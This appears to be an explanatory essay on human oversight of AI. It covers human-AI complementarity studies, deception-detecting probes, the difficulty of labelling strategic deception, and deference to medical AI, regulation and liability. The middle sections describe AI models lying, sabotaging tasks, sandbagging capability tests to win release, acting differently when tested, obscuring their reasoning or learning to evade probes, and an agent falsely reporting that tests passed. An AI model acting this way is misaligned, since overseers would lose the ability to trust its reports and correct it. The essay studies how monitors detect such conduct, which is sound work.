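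Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right, but seeing both also led them into errors they would have avoided alone. Quotations helped without leading raters into such errors. A rater can read a quotation and decide whether it supports the sentence, and a quotation can be sound even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. Opposing arguments did no harm either, though Jain and colleagues suspect that raters may have ignored them.

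When a larger group saw the quotations and judged the uncertain sentences, combining their verdicts with the AI's raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Part of that gain may have come from practice, because the 89.3% reached with unaided raters came from the first round, while the later group was open to people from the earlier experiments. In a further round with practised raters, the combination reached 90.3% when the raters worked unaided. Quotations no longer made a significant difference to raters' accuracy, and those who saw the AI's full output were less accurate than those who saw none of it.

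### Help where the AI is wrong

Fact-checking suits this approach because a web page can often settle the question. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested similar methods on a wider range of tasks, from difficult science questions to deciding whether an AI agent was sabotaging its work. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 68.9% of the 952 test questions correctly, while the human raters' majority answer was correct on 49.9%. Choosing between the two answers by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of about four questions. The study was far too small to establish a gain of that size.

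There was little to gain, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The raters were members of the public, and experts might have corrected the AI more often on the science questions.

For the questions on which the AI was least confident, Xu and colleagues showed raters its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 such questions in the test set, the raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right (consistent with 8 more correct answers out of 46) and by 5.3 points where it was wrong (consistent with 4 more out of 76). Chance could explain the second increase.

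These figures support a weaker conclusion than over-reliance, which is how Xu and colleagues interpret them. When the AI was wrong, raters did no worse with help than without it, and may have done slightly better, whereas in the fact-checking study, wrong verdicts with reasoning made raters less accurate than they were alone. Most of the benefit came on questions the AI had already answered correctly, which needed no human correction. Raters also tended to settle on the first of the two answers even when the second was right.

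Another kind of help split each question into smaller ones and gave people the parts the AI was unsure about. It raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve the detection of deception. When a conversation contained gardening advice, for example, the AI wrote smaller questions about gardening but none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

The deception tasks were also where people and the AI made the most different mistakes. In a set of tasks about sabotage by AI agents, people noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, and the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. Combining their judgments should therefore have been especially useful, but on the deception tasks the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so nothing indicated whom to believe when they disagreed.

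### A larger test with safety tasks

The largest of these linked studies, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, by Shi, Christ and colleagues, appeared in October 2026. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Some questions were about whether a plan for a household robot or other agent was dangerous, some were about whether a language model was lying, and others tested facts or reasoning. Three people usually answered each question, and the study used their most common answer as the human answer.

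The people were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was right on 65.3%. Both were right on 49.8% and both were wrong on 22.0%. Only the people were right on 12.7%, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore have been right on 78.0%.

A second AI would have been a less useful partner than the people. Errors had a correlation of 0.41 between people and an AI, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. Always picking the better of the two AIs' answers would have given 74.9% accuracy, compared with 78.1–79.1% for people paired with either AI. So agreement between two AIs is less reassuring than agreement between a person and an AI, at least when they are equally accurate.

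Shi and colleagues tested two forms of help. In one, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, with a reason for each. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% with the possible answers and 64.5% with the split task.

Those averages include a large loss on the questions that the AI got wrong when working alone. For Sonnet, human accuracy on these questions was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with its suggestions. For Gemini and the divided task, the figures were 36.2% and 21.8%. On the questions that the AI got right, human accuracy was 7.3 points higher with Sonnet's help and 11.5 points higher with Gemini's.

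Sonnet got about 1,370 questions wrong. Unaided people answered about 500 of those correctly, but people who saw Sonnet's suggestions answered only about 280 correctly. As a result, even someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the person could reach only about 72.4% accuracy when people saw suggestions, down from 78.0% when they did not. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with suggestions and to 84.9% with the divided task, which is a bad trade if the check is meant to stop dangerous plans.

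These comparisons are observational. The researchers collected each condition as a separate study and cannot establish that they assigned people at random, so the people who received help may differ from those who did not. The assistants had no web search, although the AIs used for comparison had it on two sets of factual questions. On one of those sets, human accuracy was 26.3 points lower with Sonnet's suggestions, and a weak assistant may explain part of that difference.

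The AI's suggestions still seem to have drawn raters away from the right answer. When Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong but another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about lying models and 16% of the time on questions about which reply a person would prefer. They didn't know how Sonnet had ranked the suggestions, so the explanations or the wording probably made the wrong answer attractive.

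Shi and colleagues also used software to choose between the human's answer and the AI's. They tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and kind of help, most with several rules for choosing. Even with the best rule for each combination, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

By the formula in the previous section, software that chooses between Sonnet's answers and those of unaided people must settle more than 55% of their disagreements correctly to beat Sonnet alone. Confidence was a poor guide to which answer was right. Sonnet's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73, and agreement among raters separated right human answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.64. Another method, which chose by the content of the question, found more of the useful human corrections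 but also overruled more of Sonnet's correct answers.

The fact-checking study probably did better because people were more accurate than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was low. A developer can test in advance whether this holds, using questions with known answers. If it doesn't, sending uncertain cases to people may gain nothing. To keep people's independent corrections, the developer can collect their judgements first, as PRAIM did, and then show them evidence instead of a verdict.

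### Flags from inside the model

So far, the raters could at least read what the AI was criticising. Other flags come from the internal activity of the model under inspection, which no reader of its answers can see. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before it produces each word. A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to predict a property of the text from these numbers, such as whether the answer is a lie. The usual kind multiplies each number x by a weight w, then adds up the results and a constant b:

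score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

If the score is above a threshold, the probe flags the answer. The answer itself may look entirely ordinary.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one way to obtain the training examples. A user asks the model whether a statement is true, and the model has hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. An answer counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and answered wrongly about a statement it otherwise judges correctly. Training then finds weights that give lies high scores and honest answers low ones.

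In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probes distinguished honest from deceptive answers in several test scenarios with AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers. But if only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, roughly 9% of such a probe's flags would be correct, even if it worked as well on real deception as on the test scenarios.

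*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that similar probes gave high scores to one model that was deliberately underperforming, but also gave false positives and failed to detect the same behaviour in another model.

A probe can also learn a shortcut. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) points out that when training examples differ only in their instructions, a probe can also use any change of style that the instructions cause. If a model told to deceive writes shorter answers, a probe could learn to detect short answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes and treats the choice of training examples as the biggest difference between them. Some of these probes were presented as deception detectors but had in effect learnt to detect lies, which are only one way to deceive someone.

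One precaution is to test a probe on kinds of lie it was not trained on. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses several, including a model that tries to convince a user that it is human and a model that denies knowing the user's gender after being told to keep it secret. A probe that works on all of them is less likely to depend on one shortcut. But researchers staged all of these lies, so success would not show that the probe detects deception a model attempts for reasons of its own.

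### Why deception has no answer key

Developers worry most about strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. For example, a model might hide an ability during a safety test in order to be released. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty. Without such labels, nobody can calculate how often a probe's flags are right.

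A model may give a false answer out of habit, without a strategy to deceive. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learnt that whining opens the door. Similarly, developers can train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. The model misleads her, but perhaps without internally representing what she will believe. A probe might detect this habit but miss strategic deception, or the reverse.

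The model may also be playing a role. One test tells the model that it is a secret service agent guarding documents, gives it a reason to hide a security breach, and has the president ask whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely said yes, but surrounded the reply with descriptions of the agent's posture and steady voice, as a novel might. An actor who speaks false lines on stage is not trying to deceive the audience, and it is unclear whether the model was doing anything different.

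Instructions can change what the model appears to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and had trouble getting it to drop the claim. If the instruction really changed its belief, its statement that it was Qwen was false but honest. A test that scored the statement as a lie would count a probe that didn't flag it as wrong.

The same work gives some evidence that models can recognise tests. The researchers asked several models whether certain test prompts were likely to come up in real use, and the larger, newer ones mostly answered that they were implausible. When asked who had probably written the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have prompted the suspicion. But if a model behaves differently once it recognises a test, a probe's score on that test may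 be a poor guide to how reliable the probe's flags are in ordinary use.

The clearest labels come from models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because a stated plan to mislead the user usually makes the answer easy to label as deceptive. But this method counts every deceptive answer without a written plan as honest. A probe tested on these labels could score well by detecting only written plans, which a person or another AI could have read without the probe.

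In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought that models still needed written reasoning for complicated deception. They expected this to change as models became able to do more without writing it down, to disguise what they write, or to reason in numbers instead of words. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less monitorable, meaning that overseers can learn less from it about what the model is doing. When reasoning is less monitorable, probes are more necessary, but researchers also lose some of the labels they need to test them.

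Staged examples may still be good enough, since methods trained on simple cases have often worked on harder ones. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can currently show that probes work on strategic deception, but they do not claim that probes will fail on it.

### What to do with a probe's flag

Smith and colleagues argue that developers need evidence of a detector's value before they take costly steps in response to its flags, such as investigating more deeply or pausing deployment. That is reasonable for a pause, but a quick investigation needs much less evidence. If 9% of flags were correct, checking one would be worthwhile whenever catching a real deception did more than about ten times as much good as a needless check did harm. The 9% is a guess, because nobody knows how common deception is, but a check that takes a few minutes would be worthwhile even if the true figure were much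 lower.

Suppose an AI agent reports that it tested a program and every test passed, and a probe flags the report. The overseer can hold the program back for an hour, run the tests again and read the log of the agent's commands. If a test fails, or the log contains no tests, the report was false, and the overseer should reject the program whether the agent lied or made a mistake. If the agent did run the tests and they pass again, the overseer can release the program without learning why the probe fired.

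Actions are especially useful evidence. A model can contradict itself in conversation without revealing which statement it believes. But if an agent says it has deleted a file and then opens that file, the action suggests that it didn't believe what it said.

When an overseer has no outside way to check a model's claim, they can ask the question again in a situation where a false answer would achieve nothing, or after telling the model that the user already knows the truth. If the answer changes when lying has no benefit, the model is more likely to have been lying strategically, while an unchanged answer looks more like a mistake or a habit. Each version needs several runs because a model's answers vary by chance. Asking the model whether it lied gives weaker evidence, since a model that is keeping up a lie may lie again.

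A second probe helps most if it was trained on a different kind of example, because two probes trained on the same staged lies may rely on the same shortcut. Developers should also be careful about training the model until the flags stop. Smith and colleagues warn that models may learn to obscure their written reasoning if training rewards depend on it, and a model could likewise learn to deceive in a way the probe does not detect.

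Sometimes the flag concerns a safety test. Suppose a model scores badly on a test of hacking skill, its developer takes the low score as a reason to release it, and a probe flags many of its wrong answers. The flags do not prove that the model failed on purpose. The developer can repeat the test with different wording, and then again after briefly training the model on similar problems. A sudden large improvement would suggest that the model already had the skill. Until those results are in, the developer should delay the release or find another reason to believe the model is safe, because the low score may not show what it can do.

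## Whether a good record is enough

Sometimes no further check is possible. Suppose an AI aid examines a man's routine scan and flags the early stage of a disease that no other test can detect yet. His doctor sees nothing wrong on the scan. The hospital had earlier run the aid without showing doctors its flags, and 30% of the patients it flagged but doctors cleared later developed the disease. Early treatment involves drugs with unpleasant side effects. The benefit of treating the man if he has the disease is four times the harm of treating him if he is healthy.

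By the earlier formula, treatment is worthwhile on average if the chance of disease is above 1 / (4 + 1), or 20%. The record therefore favours treating him, although his doctor cannot point to anything on the scan that supports treatment. If she treated him, she would be deferring to the aid, which means accepting its verdict because of its source, without judging the reasons for it. Philosophers disagree about whether a good record makes that reasonable.

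### Believing what nobody can follow

The case for relying on a record goes back to the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made a good cup today, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was just luck.

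Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply Goldman's theory to computer simulations, which involve far too many steps for anyone to follow. Under their version, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, even if nobody can survey how it reached them. Goldman's theory does not require people to know that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek want researchers to have reasons to think that their checks work, because a check can be faulty. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated is worthless if its random-number generator does not produce random numbers.

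They describe four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The last column of the table applies them to the aid that flagged the man.

| Source | For a simulation | For the man's aid |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Does the program solve its equations correctly, and do the results match measurements? | Mainly validation: did the flagged patients develop the disease? |
| Robustness analysis | Do different models give the same result? | Does a different kind of network flag the same scans? |
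| History of successes and failures | How have past uses turned out? | How has the aid done at other hospitals? |
| Expert knowledge | Do specialists find the result credible? (A weak source alone) | Very little, since doctors see nothing |

So even reliabilists usually ask for more than a run of correct answers. Each source also needs its own support. The 30% figure is only as reliable as the follow-up that established who developed the disease, which depends on the accuracy of later diagnoses. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of support ends.

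Under reliabilism, the doctor is also not justified in believing that the man has the disease, because 70% of such flags are wrong, but she is justified in believing that he has about a 30% chance of having it. Much of the philosophical debate is about whose verdict to believe, but a doctor can believe that her patient is probably healthy and still be right to offer him the drugs.

The same distinction affects a principle that Bjerring and Busch defend in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. If a doctor knows of a source that is more knowledgeable, accurate and reliable than she is, she should align her verdict with it, other things being equal. A family doctor who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt the specialist's opinion, and Bjerring and Busch see no difference if the better source is an AI. This sounds right, but it matters whether "more reliable"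 means overall or in the case at hand. The man's aid may be more accurate than his doctor overall, yet when it flags a patient whom a doctor has cleared, the doctor is right 70% of the time. Taken literally, the principle implies that she should stand by her own verdict. But it would be a mistake for her to then do nothing, because she would be ignoring how much harm a missed case does.

### Medicines that nobody understood

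Doctors have long used treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Wrong explanations can also do harm. For much of the 20th century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscles beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that women survived just as long after less drastic operations. A doctor who insists on an explanation may therefore prefer a plausible theory to a method that works.

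This is a good argument against rejecting an aid just because it is opaque. But a trial of lithium shows what happens when doctors give people lithium, whereas an aid's record usually shows only how accurate its predictions were. An aid can predict accurately and still lead doctors to harm patients. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learnt that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals gave these patients intensive care straight away. If a doctor had sent them home because the model rated them low risk, they would have missed the care that lowered their risk.

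The comparison with lithium is closest when researchers have tested acting on the flags, as in the Taiwanese trial of mortality alerts. In the man's case, the silent trial shows how many flagged patients develop the disease, but not whether the drugs help them. If the evidence for the drugs comes from patients whose disease was already visible on a scan, the benefit for someone at an earlier stage could be larger or smaller, and the 20% threshold would change too.

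### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

People who agree that an aid deserves deference still disagree about what the doctor should do with her own opinion. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, distinguishes two views. Under what he calls AI preemptionism, the aid's output replaces the user's own reasons. Under the total evidence view, which he prefers, the output is one more reason to weigh with the rest.

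The argument for replacement comes from work on human authorities by philosophers such as Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. If a source is right more often than you are, mixing in your own judgement usually makes you less accurate. Suppose an aid and a doctor disagree on 100 cases and the aid is right on 70. A doctor who always follows the aid is right on 70, while one who overrules it on 30 cases, with no insight into which ones it got wrong, can expect to be right on only 58 (49 of the 70 where she follows the aid and 9 of the 30 where she doesn't).

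But sometimes the doctor does know something that the aid was never given. Suppose she overrules it on only 10 of the 100 cases, each time for this reason, and she is right on 8 of them. The aid is then right on 68 of the other 90, so together they get 76 right, six more than if the aid had replaced her.

Information the aid lacks can greatly change a single patient's odds. Suppose the man mentions that a genetic test at another hospital found a variant carried by 5% of people with the disease and 50% of people without it. The aid received only the scan. Because the variant is ten times as common among people without the disease, it divides his odds of disease by ten, from 3 to 7 down to 3 to 70. His chance of having the disease falls from 30% to about 4%, far below the threshold. He should not take the drugs, but a doctor who let the aid's verdict replace her own reasons would have given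 them to him.

That calculation assumes that the flag does not already reflect the variant. If the aid had also received the genetic result, the 30% might already account for it, and the doctor would be counting it twice. Even if the aid had only the scan, the 30% might partly reflect the variant, because the variant might affect how the organ looks. Lange warns that users tend to assume that a successful AI has already considered whatever they know. A hospital can guard against this fairly easily by listing the aid's inputs, since even the makers of an opaque network know what they feed into it.

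The 30%, however, already accounts for the doctor's failure to see anything on the scan, because it comes from patients whom doctors had cleared. If she lowered it to 15% because the scan looks normal to her, she would again be counting the same evidence twice. With the right kind of record, the aid's figure should replace her ordinary impression of the scan, and she should adjust it only for what makes this patient different from the others in the record. That might include an unusually good view of the organ, if she can show that such views make doctors more accurate.

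Evidence from eye medicine suggests that what humans know can matter a good deal. Bjerring and Busch cite a 2018 study by De Fauw and colleagues in which a deep-learning system decided how urgently patients with retinal disease should see a specialist. It erred on 5.5% of scans, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists. The gap shrank considerably when the clinicians could also use the patient's history and notes, as they normally would.

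Doctors may see special circumstances too often. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. But such decisive facts are rare, and an expert who overrides the formula on every hunch will do worse than the formula. A hospital could ask doctors to record the fact behind each override and later check how often the overrides were right.

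Lange's own rule is more cautious than either extreme. Users should defer to the aid unless the question lies outside its validated domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or they have reasons that the aid plausibly did not consider. The rule is sensible, but it fits awkwardly with his claim that the aid's output is just one reason among others, because it has the user either defer or not. The third exception is also a problem for unconfirmed flags. If the man's doctor counts as comparably reliable, users should not defer whenever she sees nothing, so the aid could never help with a case she had missed. Working with the probability avoids this problem because nobody has to decide who is the authority.

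### What the doctor can tell the patient

Bjerring and Busch defend the duty to follow a better source but argue that it conflicts with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and decide together. They imagine a patient called Mary. A network trained on the records of millions of people estimates her risk of developing an aggressive breast cancer at 92%, based on hundreds of variables that nobody can disentangle. Mary wants to know why her risk is so high, and her doctor can only reply that the network is very accurate. Later the network ranks removing both breasts as far more likely to succeed than the hormone treatment she would prefer, and again her doctor cannot tell her why. Chan, a philosopher at Lanzhou University, also argues that doctors who use black-box algorithms compromise proper patient care.

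Bjerring and Busch reject the comparison between relying on a network and prescribing lithium. They argue that even when nobody knows how a drug works, the doctor can describe who took part in the trials, how the researchers tested the drug and what they found. But a network's prediction might depend on a combination of coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy that makes no sense to anyone.

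This answer compares how a drug is tested with how a network works internally. If we instead compare how each is tested, the difference mostly disappears. The man's doctor can tell him how many patients the aid flagged even though doctors had cleared them, that 30 in every 100 of these patients developed the disease, and how their ages and general health compare with his. Most people learn no more than that about a drug before they take it. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, similarly treats rigorous validation as central to supporting the autonomy of patients and doctors.

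Still, a good record can't replace a reason, which lets patients check whether a general finding fits their own case. Patients often know things about themselves that their doctors don't. Suppose the hormone treatment scored badly because many women stop taking it when the side effects begin. If Mary knew this and was confident that she would finish the course, she could reasonably conclude that the low score did not apply to her.

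*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that explanations produced after the fact can help clinicians justify their decisions, even though they only approximate what the system did. They might help Mary too, but she would need to know how rough they are. If an explanation listed poor adherence as the cause when the real cause was her type of tumour, she could turn down the better treatment because of that error.

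A patient's decision also depends on more than what the aid assesses. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker delegated the decision to the tool by following it, but its accuracy about distance did not make it a good delegate for deciding how to get through a storm.

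The man's aid estimates whether he has a disease, so even a perfect record would not settle whether he should take the drugs. If he is a pianist and the drugs often cause numb fingers, needless treatment might harm him as much as useful treatment would help him. His threshold for treatment would then be 50%, and he could sensibly refuse at 30%. This is a reason to give patients the probability of disease and the likely effects of treatment, not just a recommendation. Bjerring and Busch agree that doctor and patient may choose a different treatment if the AI's recommendation conflicts with the patient's values.

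### Reliance, trust and blame

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that patients can rely on an AI but cannot trust it. He describes a thief who has noticed that a homeowner leaves her house at nine every Monday. The thief relies on her to leave again next Monday, but he doesn't trust her the way a man in chronic pain trusts the doctor who has supported him for 15 years. On many philosophical accounts, trusting people means counting on their goodwill, or holding that they ought to do what we rely on them to do. An AI has no goodwill and no obligations. If it makes a fatal misdiagnosis, blaming it would be pointless, and people would instead hold its designers, the doctor or the hospital responsible.

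Hatherley accepts that ordinary instruments cause little difficulty, because patients rely on the thermometer but trust the doctor who interprets it. He expects this to change as AI outperforms doctors. Doctors would then have to give the AI's conclusions more weight than their own, and patients would come to depend on something that cannot care about them.

But even if the doctor gives great weight to the aid, the man still needs her to find out whether the record applies to him, be honest about the 30%, ask what matters to him and watch for side effects. He can trust her to do this while they both rely on the aid. Hatherley's concern is more convincing when a hospital allows her two minutes per patient and expects her to pass on whatever the aid recommends.

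Responsibility is a harder problem. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, discusses it for scientific research, where people constantly depend on work they cannot check and manage this by trusting colleagues who can answer for it. A biologist who doesn't understand her microscope can trust the engineers who do. Koskinen argues that when even the developers cannot understand how an AI reaches its results, nobody can take full and informed responsibility for it. She thinks Durán and Formanek accurately describe how scientists use such systems but leave out responsibility.

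One of her examples is a strange failure of image classifiers. Researchers designed a small, colourful patch that anyone could print and place in a scene. The classifiers then labelled the whole picture a toaster, whatever else was in it, and the reason was not entirely clear. Testing revealed the weakness, but no engineer knew about it beforehand, so none could have warned users.

Koskinen considers two possible solutions. One is a thinner idea of trust, in which trusting a machine just means believing that it is worth relying on and that one is entitled to rely on it. The other treats the scientist and the AI as a single extended agent, with the human responsible for the whole. She finds that neither fits the kind of trust scientists need to have in one another.

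A more practical reply is to divide the responsibility. Someone chose the data that trained the man's aid, and someone set its cut-off. Someone at the hospital judged the record good enough, and his doctor decided that it applied to him. These people understand their own decisions and can answer for them. They may never be able to explain why a particular flag was wrong, but the same is often true when a drug with a good record injures one patient. Dividing the responsibility works only if the hospital assigns the duties in advance. Otherwise, if a healthy man receives harmful drugs and his family asks why, they may find that everyone involved was relying on somebody else.

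The doctor's share of the blame should also depend on what she was told. Sterz and colleagues hold an overseer morally responsible if she has power over the outcome, self-control and sufficient knowledge. The man's doctor can refuse to treat him, but if nobody has given her the 30% figure, she has no sound basis for deciding whether to refuse. Most of the blame for a bad decision then belongs to whoever left her to decide without it.

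### Losing the skill to notice failure

Lange also discusses the worry that experts who always defer to AI will gradually lose the ability to tell when it is wrong. He argues the point without data, but there is now some evidence for it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the drop.

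Lange replies that his rule keeps people engaged because they have to watch for its exceptions. This seems optimistic, because people stop watching when exceptions are rare, however clear their instructions are. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job that may be so uneventful that a normal person cannot help daydreaming.

A doctor loses very little skill by deferring to an AI on flags she can't confirm, since her skill didn't help with those cases anyway. She loses skill when she stops reading scans carefully because the AI will read them too. If she has to record her own reading before she sees the AI's output, she stays in practice.

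Even a skilled doctor might not notice that the aid had begun to fail on these cases. Suppose a new scanner reduces the share of correct unconfirmed flags from 30% to 10%. A doctor who sees ten such flags a year would expect one correct flag instead of three, but even with a healthy aid she would have a 15% chance of seeing one or none. A group of hospitals with 200 flags a year would expect 20 correct flags instead of 60, a drop too large to put down to chance. Detecting this kind of failure is therefore a job for whoever keeps the record. Individual doctors are still better placed to notice a scan that belongs to another patient, or a flag for disease in an organ the patient had removed years ago.

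### What European and American rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article sets no rule for what an overseer should do about a flag they cannot confirm, so the man's doctor would be free to follow the aid or overrule it.

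For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, Article 14 is much stricter. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, however good the system's record is. This requirement does not apply to police, border and asylum work where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

The strict rule makes sense because acting on a false match could mean arresting an innocent person, whereas many medical flags lead only to another scan. But two verifiers are less of a safeguard than they seem. When a system searches millions of photographs for the most similar face, its false matches tend to be people who look alike, so both verifiers may make the same mistake.

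None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists, including biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing EU safety law, including many medical devices. Sterz and colleagues also report a more basic criticism, that human oversight may serve mainly to make imperfect systems look acceptable. They point out the irony that developers often build an AI to improve on human experts and then rely on those same experts to catch its errors.

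In the United States, a doctor's ability to judge the reasons for a recommendation helps determine whether software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts decision software that meets four conditions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies them in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance which it revised in January 2026. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The professional must also be able to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

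The man's aid fails this test twice, because it analyses a scan and his doctor cannot review the basis of the flag. The aid can still be legal, but the FDA regulates it as a device, and its maker generally has to show that it is safe and effective. The American approach is thus close to a compromise between the two philosophical camps, because software can avoid device regulation if doctors can judge its reasons, and otherwise its maker has to provide evidence that it works.

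Both halves of this compromise have weaknesses. Doctors who can read an AI's reasons do not necessarily catch its mistakes, as the experiments on explanations showed. Many devices reach the American market by being substantially equivalent to an older product, and that route may not require any data on how often the flags are right when a doctor sees nothing. Since the 2026 revision, the FDA also no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

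### How jurors judge an ignored flag

Regulators let the man's doctor overrule the aid, but a jury might still hold that against her. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to imagine a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and to decide whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

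When the radiologist worked without AI, about 56% of participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 65% in the cancer case. When an AI correctly flagged the problem and the radiologist disagreed, the figures rose to about 73% and 79%. When the AI also missed the problem, the figures were roughly the same as without AI, so agreeing with a mistaken AI gave the radiologist no clear protection.

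Some participants also learnt how often the AI's flags were false. In the brain-bleed case, this reduced support for the patient from 73% to about 49%. In the cancer case, support fell only to about 73%, a drop that chance could explain. A defence lawyer would therefore want the AI's record in evidence. The most relevant figure would be the share of correct flags among patients a doctor had cleared.

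An earlier experiment suggests that jurors do not always punish doctors for following an AI either. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice were blamed less than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care were blamed no less than those who followed it.

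Unlike a real jury, people who read a short account and answer questions hear no expert witnesses and do not deliberate. Many real malpractice claims are also settled or otherwise never reach a jury. But doctors who believe that jurors think this way have a reason to act on flags they would otherwise dismiss. A missed cancer can lead to a lawsuit years later, while a patient who had an unnecessary scan rarely sues.

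This can push doctors well past the point where acting helps patients. In the man's case, the benefit of treating a true case is 4 and the harm of treating a healthy person is 1. If the fear of a lawsuit makes a missed case feel nearly five times as bad to the doctor, she counts the benefit of treating as 19, and her threshold drops from 20% to 5%. She would then give the drugs to patients with a 10% chance of disease. Of every 100 such patients, 10 would gain 4 each and 90 would lose 1 each, a net loss of 50.

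A hospital can reduce this pressure by deciding in advance which flags to follow up and which a doctor may dismiss, and recording the evidence for that policy. A doctor who dismissed a flag under the policy could show that she had followed a considered rule instead of her own impression of one scan. Courts would not have to accept the rule, but jurors would at least see the flags that doctors were right to dismiss, as well as the one that turned out to be correct.
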